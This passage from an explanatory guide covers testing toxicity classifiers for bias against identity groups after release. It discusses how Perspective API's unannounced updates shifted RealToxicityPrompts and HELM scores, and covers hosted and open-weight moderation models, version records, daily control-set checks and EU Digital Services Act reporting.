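Even Version A's improvement could be due to chance. Suppose it caught 12 abusive comments about gay people that the old version had missed, and missed 9 that the old version had caught. The false negative rate fell by 1 point, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2. The platform should decide in advance how large a rise it would accept. Version A passes if the limit is 3 points, but if the limit is 1 point, the platform needs more labeled abusive comments to determine whether it passes.

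Version C may also be better than it looks. Suppose raters mislabeled 30 of the 300 comments about gay people that they marked toxic, and these 30 are friendly uses of reclaimed slurs. Suppose also that the old version flagged all 30 and Version C flags none. These comments would then account for the whole rise in missed abuse. With correct labels, the false positive rate for comments about gay people would fall from 15.6% under the old version to 6.7% under Version C, and both versions would miss 45 abusive comments. Before rejecting Version C, the platform should have people who know how gay people use these words read the comments it newly missed.

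## Keeping the check valid after release

A platform's test results apply only to the version it tested. A platform that runs the classifier itself knows when that version changes. But one that sends comments to another company's service, as Perspective's users did for years, may not be told when the company replaces the model, and its published error rates would then apply to a classifier no longer in use.

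### What an unannounced update did to published scores

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 web sentences that researchers use to test whether language models write toxic text. Its creators split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation and scored both with Perspective before September 2020. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same texts in February 2023.

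At a threshold of 0.5, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The paper reports a 49% fall, but its counts give 46%. The highest scores changed most. Of the 25,000 full sentences that originally scored at least 0.75, only 5,228 still did.

The update also affected HELM, a public benchmark that keeps adding new language models. HELM scored each model's text when the model joined and kept the result, so it had scored some models with an older version of Perspective than others. Pozzobon and colleagues found the ranking changes mentioned earlier when they rescored the saved text of all 37 models in April 2023, when HELM was less than six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell three places although its result hadn't changed.

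A bias check can go wrong in the same way if it mixes old and new scores. Suppose an update to the classifier in the worked example has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. The false positive rate falls from 12% to 7% for the identity group and from 2% to 1% for the background. If the platform rescores only the comments about the group and compares them with its saved background results, harmless comments about the group seem 3.5 times as likely to be flagged as harmless background comments. The true figure is seven times, up from six before the update.

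### Why the drop does not show that bias fell

Jigsaw may have removed false positives between 2020 and 2023, rescaled the scores, or done both. Rescaling alone can't explain the change, because if the scores had stayed in the same order, every prompt that crossed 0.5 would have crossed it in the same direction. The 232 prompts that crossed in the opposite direction from the rest show that the order changed.

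Some of the changes were obvious corrections. The toxicity score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" dropped from 0.78 to 0.02. Many of the largest increases were for prompts with unusual swear words, such as one about "consummate bullshitters", whose score rose from 0.10 to 0.78.

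Pozzobon and colleagues also found that many prompts that stopped counting as toxic contained "black" or "white". This doesn't establish progress on identity terms, because the evidence is a word cloud, which shows which words were common in these prompts but not how common they were in the prompts that still counted as toxic. If "black" appeared in 3% of both groups, the update treated it like any other word. People hadn't labeled the prompts either, so a false positive rate can't be calculated. When the score of a prompt about Black people drops from 0.6 to 0.4, the new version has corrected an error if the prompt is harmless but made one if it is an insult.

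How the creators chose the sentences probably exaggerates the fall too. They took equal numbers from four ranges of Perspective scores, although high scores are rare on the web. The top range therefore held many sentences that the old version had overrated. Almost any new version would score those lower, even if it overrated just as many other sentences.

A platform with a labeled test set and saved scores can separate these effects by adjusting its threshold until the new version flags as many comments as the old one did. In the worked example, if the group's false positives return to 84 and the new version flags the same comments as the old one, the update only rescaled the scores. If the group instead has 60 false positives and no more missed abuse than before, the bias has probably fallen.

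### Perspective's last scores

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues identified 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training text. Another 83 compared other classifiers with it, and 18 were critiques. Users could not request a particular version or read a list of changes. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all.

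Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after Perspective closes, so Hartmann and colleagues sent it 77 public datasets between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and archived the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive covers HateCheck, Dixon and colleagues' template sentences, and nearly two million entries from Civil Comments. For each text, it gives the time of the query and six scores, including toxicity and identity attack. It doesn't include the texts, so researchers have to fetch them from the original datasets and match them by record number.

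Anyone can combine these scores with the datasets' human labels to calculate Perspective's final error rates for each identity group at any threshold. A platform can also score the same comments with a possible replacement, match the operating points and count the errors the replacement fixes or introduces. The results will favor a replacement that was trained on the same comments. Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, was trained on data from Jigsaw's contests, so Civil Comments is a poor test of it.

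The archive doesn't show how Perspective would have scored other texts, so a platform can't use it to test new slang or reworded templates, or to find out how Perspective scored its own users' comments. A platform that still uses Perspective can score its own test set until 31 December 2026 and save the results. The archive is also of little use for measuring progress since TOXICITY@6, except where somebody kept older scores for the same texts, as with RealToxicityPrompts.

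Perspective gave no version number, so Jigsaw could have updated it unnoticed during the three months of scoring. The archive contains two separately scored copies of some German datasets, and a difference between their scores would suggest an update. Hartmann and colleagues also cite research that found Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so the archived score for a longer comment may not reflect the part that mentions a group.

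### Hosted moderation services

OpenAI's moderation service is an obvious replacement because it is also free. It returns scores for 13 categories, including harassment and hate, but none for toxicity in general. A platform that switches has to choose new thresholds and decide what to do about comments that are merely rude.

Hartmann and colleagues criticize OpenAI's moderation service because developers request the model as "omni-moderation-latest", an alias that OpenAI can later point to a different model. In its developer guide, OpenAI says it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. However, OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. A platform that requests this version should not receive a new model without warning.

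That protection lasts only as long as OpenAI runs the dated version. OpenAI has already marked text-moderation-007, a numbered version of its older moderation model, as deprecated, which is the step before shutdown.

Staying on one model version also leaves its existing bias in place. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports performance on data available when the model came out in September 2024. Its discussion of bias repeats Markov and colleagues' description of the template examples that OpenAI added to an earlier model. It gives no error rates for any identity group, so a platform has to measure those itself.

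### Guard models and prompted language models

A platform can avoid unannounced changes by downloading an open-weight model, whose files anyone may copy and run. Many such models, including Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, read a written policy along with each comment. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a teaching page about OpenAI's model of that name, describes a typical arrangement in which the platform supplies its rules and the text to judge, and the model returns a decision such as allow, block or escalate.

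The platform then controls the model file, but the policy text also affects every decision. For example, when Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech to Hy4's instructions, the definition made the model miss more hate against immigrants. An edited policy is therefore a new version of the classifier and needs the same group-by-group test as a retrained model, even if the edit only adds an example, translates the rules or changes the answer format. Hartmann and colleagues warn that people track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its model versions.

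Platforms can also give a policy to a hosted general language model, which is becoming easier. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company released its Decisions API for general use on 22 October 2026. The API lets developers ask the small model GPT-6 Luna up to 400 questions in one request and get answers in a fixed format. A platform might ask whether a comment insults someone and whether it attacks a religion. If the platform rewords either question, it has to test again.

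Hosted general models change often. OpenAI updated the alias "chat-latest" in June, August and October 2026. Models can also change while keeping the same name. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how the two models processed images and advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A platform that had tested either model on hateful memes would have had to repeat those tests.

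A provider may also retire the model that a classifier is built on. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. It announced this on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its stated minimum notice for generally available models is normally six months. Versions that customers have trained further will stop working on the same date, and from 6 January customers can't start new training jobs on OpenAI's self-service platform. A platform that had trained GPT-4o mini on extra harmless comments about gay people would lose that correction and have to rebuild it elsewhere, perhaps in a policy text or an open-weight model.

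Some hosted models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't provide the probability of each answer, which also makes a fair comparison harder. If a model returns only "yes" or "no", the platform has no threshold to adjust and can't easily make two versions flag the same share of comments. The platform could request a score from 0 to 100 instead, but it would have to check that the scores rank comments sensibly and don't cluster on a few round numbers.

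### What to keep for each version

A platform should be able to rerun an old version of the classifier or, if the provider has withdrawn it, show exactly what it output on the test set.

| Item | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version name or downloaded file, settings, and dates of use |
| Threshold | The value for each action, such as a warning, human review or removal |
| Prompt | The full policy text, questions and examples |
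| Test set | Comments, labels, identity groups and method of selection |
| Label guidelines | Instructions to raters, and how the platform chose the raters |
| Results | Every score and decision, with the date |

The platform should keep these records itself. OpenAI scheduled its stored prompts and hosted evaluation tools to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who relied on them needed their own copies.

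After an unannounced update, a platform's saved scores may be all that is left of the old version. They are useful only if the platform knows the model didn't change between the day it saved them and the update. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a control set, a fixed collection of texts that they rescore whenever they add a model. If the control set's results change, they should rescore everything.

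A platform can rescore its control comments every day. An ordinary classifier should return the same score for the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a clear change suggests an update. A language model's output can vary more between runs, so the check has to allow for some random changes. Suppose a platform rescores 1,000 control comments daily, and random variation alone changes about 10 decisions each time. If the changes are independent, more than 20 in one day would occur by chance only about once in two years. The platform can therefore run the full test whenever more than 20 decisions change.

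The control set needs no new labels, but it should include harmless and toxic comments about each group, especially ones that score near the threshold. It will miss updates that affect only kinds of text it doesn't contain. For example, an English control set would not reveal a change in how the classifier scores Korean.

The control set also helps explain changes in live traffic. If the classifier suddenly flags twice as many comments about Muslims while its decisions on the control set stay the same, the comments have probably changed. The platform then needs to label some of the new comments.

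Not every change requires the same amount of work:

| What happened | What to do |
|---|---|
| The platform changed a threshold | Recalculate errors by group from the saved scores |
| The platform changed the model or prompt | Score the test set with both versions and compare them |
| The control set passed its limit | Rescore the test set and compare it with the saved scores |
| The platform changed its label guidelines | Relabel the test set, then recalculate errors for both the current and previous versions |
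| The mix of live comments changed, or six months passed | Label a new random sample from each group |

The six-month interval is a judgment, and a site with fast-changing slang may need a shorter one. A war or an election can also make a test out of date within days. The platform should then label new comments about the affected groups first, since these are most likely to contain uses that the old test set lacks.

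### What the EU requires platforms to report

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on their moderation. According to the European Commission, this duty began on 17 February 2024, and the reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated systems. Most small companies are exempt.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a standard form for these reports. Providers must give and explain the accuracy, precision and recall of each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of violations that the system catches. The largest platforms must also break accuracy down by official language of the member states. They first used the form for July to December 2025, with reports due by the end of February 2026.

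The form does not require a breakdown by identity group, and overall figures can hide a large gap between groups. The classifier in the worked example has an accuracy of 94.5%, a precision of 78% and a recall of 73%. It wrongly flags 12% of harmless comments about the group and 2% of other harmless comments. If it made the same number of false positives at an equal rate of 2.7% for both, all three figures would be unchanged.

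The instructions are also confusing, because they call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Among removed items alone, accuracy and precision are the same number, and recall can't be calculated without checking content that the system left up. Two platforms could therefore report figures that look comparable but measure different things. Platforms also need people to judge a sample of decisions because, as DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues, counts of what an automated system did can't show whether it was right. Platforms would overstate accuracy if they treated every removal without a successful appeal as correct, since many people never appeal.

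The breakdown by language is the most useful part for detecting bias. It could reveal a problem like Perspective's higher scores for German. But the requirement covers only official EU languages, which excludes Arabic and Hebrew, and it doesn't separate dialects.

The numbers within a report can also be hard to connect. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, found that reports often present moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions separately, without relating them. The form asks for results by type of system, not by version, so a platform that replaces its classifier in September can report one figure for July to December that combines both versions. An increase in errors after the update could then go unnoticed.

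It is unclear whether any platform has voluntarily broken down its error rates by identity group in a 2025 or 2026 report. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025, which is separate from its reports under the Act, has no such breakdown. The EU form has space for additional explanation, so a platform that already measures false positives and missed abuse by group could publish those rates there, with the classifier version and date of each test.
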